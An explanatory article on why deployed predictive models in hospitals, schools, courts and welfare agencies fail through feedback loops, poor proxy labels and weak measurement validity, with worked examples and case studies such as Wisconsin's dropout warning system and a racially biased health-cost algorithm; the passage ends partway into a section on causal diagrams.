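# How deployed machine learning systems fail in organisations: feedback loops and measurement validity

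## What happens when an organisation puts a predictive model to use

A predictive model uses what an organisation already knows about a case to estimate something it does not yet know. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and hospitals to estimate which patients are about to get worse. In machine learning, a computer program builds the model by searching past records for patterns that connect the known facts to the outcome. Once the organisation acts on the estimates, the model becomes part of a deployed system that also includes the data pipeline, staff, rules and actions through which the organisation uses it.

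An accurate model does not guarantee a useful system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from American attempts to help struggling students. In a six-year randomised trial, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect. Liu, Raji and colleagues explain that putting a predictive model to use amounts to a change of policy. The model alters how people make decisions, and the results of those decisions depend on much besides the quality of the forecasts.

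### From features to retraining

For example, a hospital may want fewer of its discharged patients to come back as emergencies, a case that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) also uses as a running example. On the day of discharge, the hospital knows each patient's age, diagnoses, earlier admissions and blood results. The model uses these inputs, called features, to make a prediction, such as a 40% chance of readmission within 30 days.

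The organisation uses the model's prediction to make a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a fixed threshold determines the decision. For instance, every patient with a score above 30% gets a phone call from a nurse and an early appointment. Often a person sees the score and then decides. The nurse may know that a patient lives with a daughter who is a doctor, and call someone else instead. The patient then either returns within 30 days or does not, and the hospital records that outcome beside the patient's features as a new row of data. Some months later, the hospital's analysts retrain the model, fitting it again on records that include the new rows, and use the new version to score the next patients.

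Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw the same chain but add a quantity, *θ*, behind the features *x* and the outcome *y*. *θ* is what the decision-maker wants to know about the person, and both *x* and *y* are imperfect measurements of it. It is called the construct, and often nobody can observe it directly. The hospital wants to know whether a patient will fall seriously ill again for lack of support, but it records readmission to its own wards. Readmission is a proxy label, the recorded quantity a model predicts in place of the construct. It has obvious gaps, since a patient who dies at home or goes to a different hospital counts as a success.

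### What the standard tests take for granted

Before launch, analysts usually set aside part of their records, fit the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the outcomes in the part they held out. This test exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases. It is informative about future patients only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning the same mix of patients and the same relation between features and outcome. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to the common habit of shuffling records before splitting them, because a shuffled test can use March's patients to predict February's. They want the test cases to come later than the training cases. This is good advice, but if the hospital collected all its records before it had a model, even the later cases don't show what happens once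 the model is in use.

The figure usually reported from such a test is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the cases, halving every predicted probability would not change it. A check of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal that error. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients with a score of 40% should come back. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer clinicians, advises against using a model with a high AUC if its calibration is poor and it brings no net benefit over existing practice. Rare outcomes require even more caution because the imbalance between cases and non-cases can obscure clinically important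 weaknesses, according to *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*.

Both measures compare an earlier prediction with a later outcome. They therefore assume that nothing the prediction set in motion changed the outcome in between. A small invented example shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose 1,000 patients leave the hospital each month, 100 of them with a true readmission risk of 40% and the other 900 with a risk of 10%, and suppose the model gives exactly these figures. If nobody acts, 130 patients return and calibration is perfect. With only two score levels, the AUC equals ½ + ½(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the share of returning patients with the high score and *b* the share of the others with it:

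- Without the calls: ½ + ½(40/130 − 60/870) ≈ 0.62
- With the calls: ½ + ½(20/110 − 80/890) ≈ 0.55

The second line shows the results if nurses call the 100 high-risk patients and prevent half of their readmissions. The number of patients who return falls to 110, but the model looks worse because patients with a predicted risk of 40% now return at a rate of 20% and the AUC has dropped.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a warning of septic shock that prompts clinicians to give fluids and hydrocortisone at once. The patient's blood pressure never falls, so the warning is recorded as a false alarm. They point out that the models that prompt the most successful interventions may end up with the lowest measured accuracy.

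An analyst who sees a model's accuracy fall will suspect distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the model itself causes. They also distinguish a change in the mix of features from a change in the relation between features and outcome. For example, a triage system changes when patients arrive but not which conditions their symptoms indicate, whereas the nurses' calls change how the features relate to the outcome.

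Retraining on newer records is the standard answer to shift. It works well when something other than the model caused the shift, because newer records then give a better picture of current conditions. When the model caused the shift, newer records include the effects of using the old model. Suppose the analysts retrain on last month's patients alone, with no column for who received a call. The new model gives the high-risk group a score of 20%, which is below the threshold of 30%, so the nurses stop calling. Readmissions climb back to 130, the next retraining restores the score of 40%, and the calls resume. Each version describes the previous month correctly but predicts the next one wrongly. The causal influence of a prediction on the outcome or population it predicts is called performativity.

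### Wrong measures and loops

The hospital with the alternating scores has a feedback loop, in which a model's output alters the data it later receives. This is a different fault from a wrong measure, although people who complain of "biased data" may mean either. A wrong measure misleads from the first day. Baumann cites a widely used American algorithm that was meant to find patients with great health needs but used their health costs as the proxy. It favoured white patients over Black patients for extra support, even without retraining. A feedback loop develops over time as people act on the model's output, and it can arise even when the label is flawless, so the hospital's scores would still swing up and down if readmission were exactly what it cared about.

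The remedies therefore also differ. A better label would not stop the swings. A column recording who received a call would help the analysts stop them, but it would not help sick patients whom a cost label overlooks.

A poorly chosen measure and a feedback loop can each make the other worse. Suppose the hospital predicts spending and assigns a care coordinator to the patients with the highest scores. The coordinator books tests and appointments, which add to those patients' recorded spending, so the next model links their features to high spending even more strongly. Patients who were ill but received little care still get low scores. Because the hospital measured spending instead of illness, the loop favours patients who were already receiving more care. (A coordinator who kept patients out of hospital might lower their spending instead, so the direction of the effect needs to be checked.)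 A feedback loop can also make a measure less valid. Before launch, readmission was a fair sign of a patient's frailty. After launch, it also reflects whether a nurse called, so its construct validity, the degree to which it captures the construct, has fallen even though its definition has not changed.

### Where a loop re-enters the chain

Pagan and colleagues classify loops by the link in the chain that the decision changes.

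| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it and so drop out of its data |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises |
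| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

The nurse's call belongs in the last row. It would change patients' lives in any case, but it forms a loop only because the hospital uses the outcome again to retrain or check the model. The call may also teach a patient to manage a heart condition, which creates an individual loop because it changes the person. One decision can therefore feed back at several points.

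Individual and feature loops are the hardest to tell apart in practice. A college applicant who studies harder becomes better prepared, whereas one who takes coaching for the entrance test may only look better prepared. Pagan and colleagues call such strategic responses adversarial, without implying malice, and acknowledge that many papers blur the two cases. They checked their scheme against 27 papers, mostly on fairness, and claim only that it covers the examples in that literature. An assessor can use it as a list of five places to look for feedback loops.

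Feedback loops can push a model's predictions in different directions. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate a loop that amplifies an error. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model built on older records estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model puts survival at 0%. Unlike the successful phone calls, these deaths would make the model look accurate.

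Engineers call an amplifying loop positive and a dampening one negative. This can be confusing because other writers use the same words for good and bad effects. The ECMO loop, for example, is positive in the engineers' sense even though it is deadly. The readmission loop is negative because a high score leads to fewer readmissions, which then lead to a lower score. It also shows that dampening does not guarantee a steady state.

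Some feedback loops correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video recommender with 1,000 users in two groups and ran one kind of loop at a time. In the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks gradually replaced the faulty measurements, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left the platform and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger, so the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In the outcome loop, a model that started without bias developed a lasting error of about 0.2 in each direction. The users and settings were invented, so the simulation shows that each result is possible but not how common it is.

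That scheme follows a single chain, but engineers at Google had already warned of loops that run through more than one. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues distinguished direct loops, where a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, where two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. An improvement in either changes what users click, and so changes the other's data. The trading models of two rival investment firms can be linked in the same way. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation on intensive-care data in which predictive models could impair other models' performance as well as their own. Sculley and colleagues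 add that loops are harder to detect when they work slowly, and that teams often feed a model's output into another system without telling the model's owners. An assessor therefore needs to identify everyone who uses the model's output.

### Why the people belong inside the system

This chain involves nurses, phone calls and staff rotas as much as software. Scholars of technology call such a combination of technical and social parts a sociotechnical system. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that designers can fall into when they leave out the social parts. The paper is about fairness, and its main example is the risk score that American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, but most of its argument also applies to accuracy and benefit.

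The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which a goal is supposed to hold. A developer may promise that certain thresholds keep racial disparity in treatment below some percentage. But judges follow only some of the tool's recommendations, and if they depart from them more often for one group, the promise may not hold. Designers fall into the portability trap when they use a tool in a setting it does not fit, which can happen even when a tool moves from one court to another.

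The formalism trap is the mistake of substituting a formula for a contested concept, such as fairness. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, had unequal error rates between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate across groups. Mathematics alone cannot establish whether fairness requires equal error rates or equal accuracy.

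A designer falls into the ripple effect trap by overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. A sentencing score that measures dangerousness may also draw attention away from rehabilitation and the other purposes of punishment, of which Selbst and colleagues count at least seven. Such changes create a feedback loop only when they affect the data, but they can matter a great deal before then.

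The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. If the hospital's patients return because they cannot afford their medicines, ranking them more accurately will help very little. Selbst and colleagues observe that a team that starts with the model and works outwards never has occasion to ask whether to build it.

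## Stating what the system is meant to change

To find out whether a model is worth building, a team has to write down the model's purpose before looking at its accuracy. The statement must name the decision the scores will affect, the action available, the outcome the organisation wants, and what it would do without a model. A school worried about dropouts might write that its counsellors choose which pupils get 100 tutoring places, that it wants more pupils to graduate on time, and that counsellors currently offer the places to pupils who failed mathematics last year.

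A program logic diagram, a tool from the evaluation of social programmes, arranges these entries in a chain from resources to goals. Liu and colleagues recommend it for predictive systems because it makes the model one change among several that the same money could buy. For the school, it might look like this:

| Stage | The school's entry | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 100 tutoring places, two counsellors, records of grades and attendance | Maintaining the model uses money meant for tutors |
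| Activity | Counsellors read the scores in September and offer places | Counsellors never open the list |
| Early result | Pupils attend and pass more courses | Pupils turn the places down |
| Goal | More pupils graduate on time | Pupils leave for reasons that tutoring cannot affect, such as needing a wage |

The statement is inadequate if it gives an accuracy figure as the goal, or if nobody can say what a counsellor will do differently after seeing a high score.

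Teams most easily forget the fourth entry, the bureaucratic counterfactual. Much research compares algorithms with human judgement, but *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) argues that American social programmes mostly allocate help by rules. Officials decide which attributes should count, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and choose by hand which categories come first. Johnson and Zhang studied this method, called categorical prioritisation, in waiting lists for housing vouchers and in formulas for school funding. The voucher rules combined local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and nobody had stated which housing outcome the rules were supposed to improve.

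The school's model therefore has to beat the failed-mathematics rule. An AUC of 0.80 is little evidence that it does until someone applies the rule to the same past pupils and compares the two lists. *A Baseline that Matters* proposes categorical prioritisation as the general benchmark for algorithms in social policy.

### Highest risk or greatest benefit

A list of the pupils most likely to drop out is not necessarily a list of the pupils whom tutoring would help most. Suppose a perfect model identifies 100 pupils with a 60% risk of dropping out and another 100 with a 30% risk. Tutoring lowers the first group's risk by 2 percentage points, perhaps because most of them are leaving to earn money, and the second group's by 10 points. The school has 100 places:

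- All places to the 60% group: 100 × 0.02 = 2 dropouts prevented
- All places to the 30% group: 100 × 0.10 = 10 dropouts prevented

Improving the risk model cannot close this gap, because the model is already perfect. Each pupil has features *X*, with *Y*(0) = 1 if the pupil would drop out without tutoring and *Y*(1) = 1 if the pupil would drop out with it. Targeting by risk ranks pupils by P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*), while targeting by benefit ranks them by P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*).

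The two rankings agree if the action cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If tutoring removed a fifth of each pupil's risk, the 60% group would gain 12 points and the 30% group only 6. A team that targets by risk assumes something like this, usually without checking it. The assumption was false in at least one large programme. American unemployment offices scored claimants on how long they were likely to draw benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Black and others, which found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Rambjer (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that even a perfectly predictive algorithm may fail to maximise welfare in job programmes, which leaves room for caseworkers to improve on it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) describe how caseworkers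 and triage nurses often face this conflict between the official priority and their own view of who would benefit.

The school may still have good reasons to target by risk. It may believe that the pupils in most danger have the strongest claim on its help, even if eight more pupils drop out as a result. It could also look for another way to help them, such as paid work on the premises. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody sees the same pupil both with and without tutoring. The school would need to compare tutored and untutored pupils, for instance by allocating some places at random. But the choice belongs in the statement of purpose, where people can argue about it.

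### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows how much an accurate ranking can leave undecided. The state's education department launched it in 2012 to score pupils in grades 5 to 8, using more than 40 features, and publishes the results on a website for school staff. The department recommends, but does not require, that schools prioritise the roughly 11% of pupils whom the system labels high risk.

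Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 pupils scored in grade 8. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80. The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, which matters little to a school that uses only the ranking, but they understated it more for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A school starting with the lowest scores would therefore reach white pupils first, although the state had built the system partly to reduce racial gaps.

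Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect on graduation with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Pupils whose adjusted score fell just below the state's threshold got the high-risk label, and nearly identical pupils just above it got the moderate-risk label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one. The estimate also covers only the step from moderate to high risk at the threshold, so it cannot show what would happen if the state switched the whole system off.

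In the same paper, Perdomo and colleagues then ask whether schools need individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about the school and district, such as cohort size, average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-and-district model. They argue that this difference hardly matters for an intervention that raises graduation rates by about 5 percentage points, since both groups have plenty of room to improve.

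That conclusion depends on the intervention working equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. The school-and-district group had better attendance and test scores, so Perdomo and colleagues think it might respond better, but it could also respond worse. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. Its main advantage is that it points to actions that individual scores cannot, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's roughly 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues attribute the pattern to segregation between Wisconsin's districts and warn against assuming that it holds in a place like New York City.

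### The advising trial at eleven universities

The 7-point rise in graduation at Georgia State University came from an eleven-university trial of a programme called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that, across the eleven universities combined, the programme had no effect, with 70% of students graduating within six years whether or not they had been assigned to it. The analysis covered 10,037 students, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college.

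At Georgia State the rate was 68% with the programme and 61% without it (*p* = 0.018). If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one of the eleven sites would have a *p*-value that low, so the difference could be luck. There are also good reasons why Georgia State might have done better. It ran the programme for six years and the others for three. Its MAAPS advisers were their students' only advisers, while most of the other universities added a second adviser beside the existing one, which confused some students and annoyed some staff. A few sites had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. Rossman and colleagues say Georgia State's advisers did not meet students more often than advisers elsewhere, but had better alerts and support systems. These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the trial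 did not vary any of the conditions separately.

The Wisconsin and Georgia State estimates are close, at 4.8 and 7 points, and the *p*-value at Georgia State implies a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 points, which overlaps heavily with Wisconsin's. The estimates are therefore weak grounds for calling Wisconsin a failure and Georgia State a success. The two systems differed most in the action taken. A Wisconsin label appeared on a website, and each school decided what to do about it, if anything. A Georgia State student got a trained adviser, regular reviews of a degree plan and a follow-up when an alert arrived. The comparisons also differed, since the Wisconsin study isolated the effect of a label while the Georgia State trial tested the entire advising package.

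The trial therefore doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied the logs of 5,269 meetings that Georgia State's MAAPS advisers held. They tested whether an adviser's choice of action was related to a student's later results after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. By this test, advisers plausibly drew on something beyond those facts in about two in three interventions, and their notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't prove the advisers chose well, and they had no access to the risk scores that the advisers saw. But if the test is even roughly right, a university that bought the software without hiring the advisers should not expect the 7 points.

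### How far life outcomes can be predicted

The Fragile Families Challenge suggested that such outcomes are harder to foresee than Wisconsin's AUC might imply. Hundreds of researchers used data that social scientists had gathered on families over 15 years to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. Machine learning did little better than simple benchmarks that used a few variables chosen by people who knew the subject, according to Liu and colleagues. In work published in 2024, Lundberg and others interviewed participants and found that events and circumstances missing from the data had shaped their lives in important ways, and more elaborate algorithms could not have recovered this missing information.

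The two findings are compatible because a ranking can be useful for deciding where to look first and still be a poor forecast for any one pupil. Wisconsin's system separates groups with quite different graduation rates, yet about seven in ten of the pupils it labels high risk graduate on time. Some of them may have done so because the label brought them help. An action that would harm or stigmatise a wrongly chosen person therefore needs a much stronger justification in the statement of purpose than an offer of tutoring does.

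### Better predictions or more help

If outcomes are hard to predict, an organisation may do better to spend its money on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when this is so. An employment office wants to find the worst-off fraction *β* of jobseekers and can screen a fraction *α* of everyone. The value *V* of its system is the share of the worst-off whom it screens. The office can raise *V* by increasing *α* or by increasing *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo introduced in 2024 for a related problem, compares the two:

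PAR = (gain in *V* from a small increase in *α*) / (gain in *V* from a small increase in *R*²)

The office should expand screening when the cost of the added capacity, divided by the cost of the improvement in prediction, is less than the PAR. For example, suppose the PAR is 2, one more percentage point of screening capacity costs €150,000, and one more point of *R*² costs €100,000. The cost ratio is 1.5, so the office should expand screening.

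In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, the PAR for small, equal increases is at least 1 whenever *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, *β* is between 3% and 50%, and *α* is no larger than *β*. Most existing systems fall in or near those ranges. Better prediction is most valuable when the office can predict almost nothing, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough capacity to screen everyone in need.

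Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model reached an *R*² of 0.15. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted over a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening 10% of jobseekers identified 28% of these cases, and screening 25% identified 56%. To identify three-quarters, the office would have had to screen about 40%. A decision tree four questions deep, which caseworkers could understand, was 1% to 8% less valuable than the complex model. An office could make up that loss by screening somewhat more people.

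This calculation measures how many people an office finds rather than how many it helps, and it assumes that an unnecessary screening does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an interview about job training but would be a bad one for a system that decides which families to investigate for child abuse. The calculation also does not solve the problem of the 100 tutoring places, where finding more of the highest-risk pupils would have been the wrong aim.

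### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the whole approach. They define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential systems, including COMPAS and the American health-cost algorithm, and raised seven objections:

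- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label may not match the goal.
- The training data may not match the place of use.
- Social outcomes resist accurate prediction.
- Adjusting an algorithm cannot repair unequal performance between groups.
- A proper appeals process uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them before critics have to prove harm.

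The first objection is closest to the statement of purpose. Supporters of prediction, notably Kleinberg and others, had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That decision requires only a forecast, because everyone knows what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem of this kind. Liu and colleagues offer a possible one in Los Angeles, where researchers predict who is about to become homeless so that the county can offer them money. If the payment is large enough to keep nearly everyone housed, the county needs only a forecast, but somebody has to establish that the payment works that well.

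The main reply is that the alternatives, unaided human judgement and rules, may be worse. Wang and colleagues accept that unaided human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased, and that it need not rest on any stated goal. With rules, an interest group can get its favoured category added to a priority list, and officials seldom test whether the list achieves anything. Johnson and Zhang think researchers have neglected these drawbacks, along with the potential of predictive algorithms to narrow inequalities. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules too, and that simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often as accurate as machine learning.

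That answer is strong against complex models but weaker against prediction itself, since a formula worked out by hand can also have the wrong target or be gamed. The reply shows only that a model might beat the existing method, so each organisation still has to check whether its own model does. Navigate, the software that supplied the risk scores to Georgia State's advisers, is one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues criticise. The trial cannot settle the dispute over Navigate, because no group of students had the same trained advisers without the scores.

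## Checking that the label measures what the organisation cares about

An organisation may not record the outcome named in its statement of purpose. Wisconsin could train its model on graduation because schools keep lists of graduates. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has only diagnoses, bills and test results, all of which depend on the patient having seen a doctor. Someone has to pick one of these as the proxy label, and a bad choice can ruin a system even if it predicts that label almost perfectly.

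### From a construct to a list of candidates

The team should define the construct in words before looking at the data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) suggests imagining what one would ask an oracle that knew the future. Its example is a child-welfare hotline, where a call worker decides which reports of abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. The worker would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

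The team then lists the outcomes it does have and writes down how each one gets into the records:

| Candidate label | How it gets into the records | How it differs from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Another report within six months | A neighbour, a relative or a professional with a duty to report calls the hotline | People report families where there is no harm and miss families where there is. At the same level of risk, poor families and families of colour attract more reports |
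| Removal from home within two years | The agency investigates and places the child elsewhere | It partly reflects the agency's own judgement, and it exists only for families that the agency investigated |

Outcomes that are missing because of an earlier decision, like the removals in the second row, need methods of their own.

Coston and colleagues call it target misalignment when a model predicts something other than what it was meant to predict. They distinguish it from attribute misalignment, where a feature has no defensible connection to the outcome (as in predicting criminality from photographs of faces), and from population misalignment, a kind of distribution shift. A label can also be accurate but incomplete. The hotline wants to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect, so a model trained on only one of them may do worse in practice than its test results suggest.

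Writing down how a figure is produced can expose a fault that nobody would notice in the figure itself. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites an example from Human Rights Watch's research on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefit.

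### Five kinds of validity

Once the team has written down the candidates, it can test them. Jacobs and Wallach bring together tests from political science, education and psychology, which have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly. The table applies five of these tests to health spending as a measure of health need.

| Type of validity | Question | Applied to health spending |
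|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the label cover every relevant part of the construct? | Spending leaves out illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Expensive patients should also have more chronic conditions |
| Discriminant | Does it separate the construct from related ones? | Spending may partly measure how easily a patient can get care |
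| Predictive | Does it predict other events that the construct should lead to? | Expensive patients should have more emergencies the following year |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Ill patients with low spending may miss out on help |

The answers are matters of degree and depend on the context, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes in its summary of this framework. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) traces the inclusion of consequences to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in 1987 that they are fundamental to a measure's validity.

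Convergent validity is easy to overrate, because the second measure may share the faults of the first. Predictive validity gives stronger evidence when data on the later event come from a different source. Coston and colleagues describe such a test of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, and the tool's developers concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. This evidence is useful because hospitals treat injuries whatever the agency decides. But scores could still predict injuries on average even if removal were a much worse measure of harm for some families than for others.

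### How unequal recording stays hidden

Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, need extra care. The hospital's records show that need for 90% of those who have it in group A but for only 60% in group B, and they never show a need that does not exist. The share of each group with a positive label is the true rate multiplied by the share recorded:

- Group A: 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%
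- Group B: 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

A model perfectly calibrated to the label will understate need by an average of 3 percentage points in group A and 12 in group B. If the recording rate is the same for everyone within a group, each score is nine-tenths of the person's true probability of need in group A and six-tenths in group B. A hospital that helps everyone with a score of at least 18% will therefore help people in group A whose true probability is at least 20%, but people in group B only if theirs is at least 30%.

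No accuracy test against the label can reveal this, because the test uses the same incomplete records. Predicting 18% for everyone in group B gives a mean squared error of about 0.148 against the label, whereas predicting the true figure of 30% gives 0.162. An analyst who picked the model with the smaller error would therefore pick the one that wrongly predicts 18%.

A fairness check against the label can lead an analyst to make a model less fair. Suppose that the groups are the same size and the features give no information about group membership, so the model gives everyone 22.5%. The analyst compares scores with labels, finds that the model overstates risk in group B, and fits a separate model for each group. After this correction, people with equal need no longer have equal scores. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn more generally in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that improving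 a model's fairness with respect to a biased label can introduce unfairness with respect to the true outcome.

### Health spending as a proxy for illness

The best-known case is an American algorithm that predicts patients' health costs. Health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for patients of a large academic hospital, along with its inputs and the patients' later costs and health. Outside researchers rarely get such access to a commercial product.

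The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider whether their patients above the 55th percentile would benefit.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Yet the algorithm predicted spending well for both groups, so an audit against its own label would have found little wrong. The difference arose because unequal access to care led to less spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

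Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. After the researchers shared their findings with the manufacturer, it confirmed the bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced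 the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health need because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so they probably had more undiagnosed illness, in which case the real gap was larger than the measured one. Neither label measures whether a patient would benefit from the programme. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the school could assign its tutors to the wrong pupils by making the same assumption.

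### Arrests and benefit claims

Courts have a similar problem measuring reoffending. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. The police never learn of many crimes, and they enforce the law more heavily in some places than in others. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that some groups are also more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. Arrest records therefore miss some offenders, as the hospital's records miss some patients, but they also include some people who committed no crime.

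Predicting only violent crime does not remove the problem, although the police presumably pursue such crime more evenly. In 2021, Fogliato and others studied police records of violent offences from 16 American states and found that the racial gap in the chance of arrest varied in size and direction with the characteristics of the crime. Applying a single adjustment to each group would therefore not correct the label.

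The label can also be too broad. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. That label covers both lies and honest mistakes. In an invented example, 2% of claims are fraudulent both among people with complicated circumstances and among everyone else, but honest mistakes occur in another 10% of claims from the first group and 3% from the second. The label rates are then 12% and 5%. Investigators following a model that predicted these rates perfectly would mostly investigate people who had made honest mistakes.

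Coston cites investigations, reported by the *Guardian* in 2024, that found the algorithm's errors differed systematically by age, disability and other characteristics. Those differences do not prove that the label was at fault, since error rates can differ between groups even with a perfect label. But an official who knew how the department recorded inaccuracies could have anticipated the problem. The same label would have been reasonable if the department had wanted to phone people and help them correct their forms, because it would then have needed to predict inaccuracy.

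### Drawing the system and trying a second label

Before testing a label, it helps to draw a causal diagram of what affects it, with arrows running from causes to effects. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides one with the features *X*, any information *Z* that only the human decision-maker has, the decision *D*, the true outcome *Y*\* and the recorded label *Y*. The link between *Y*\* and *Y* represents measurement. An arrow from *D* means the decision changes the outcome, the label or both.

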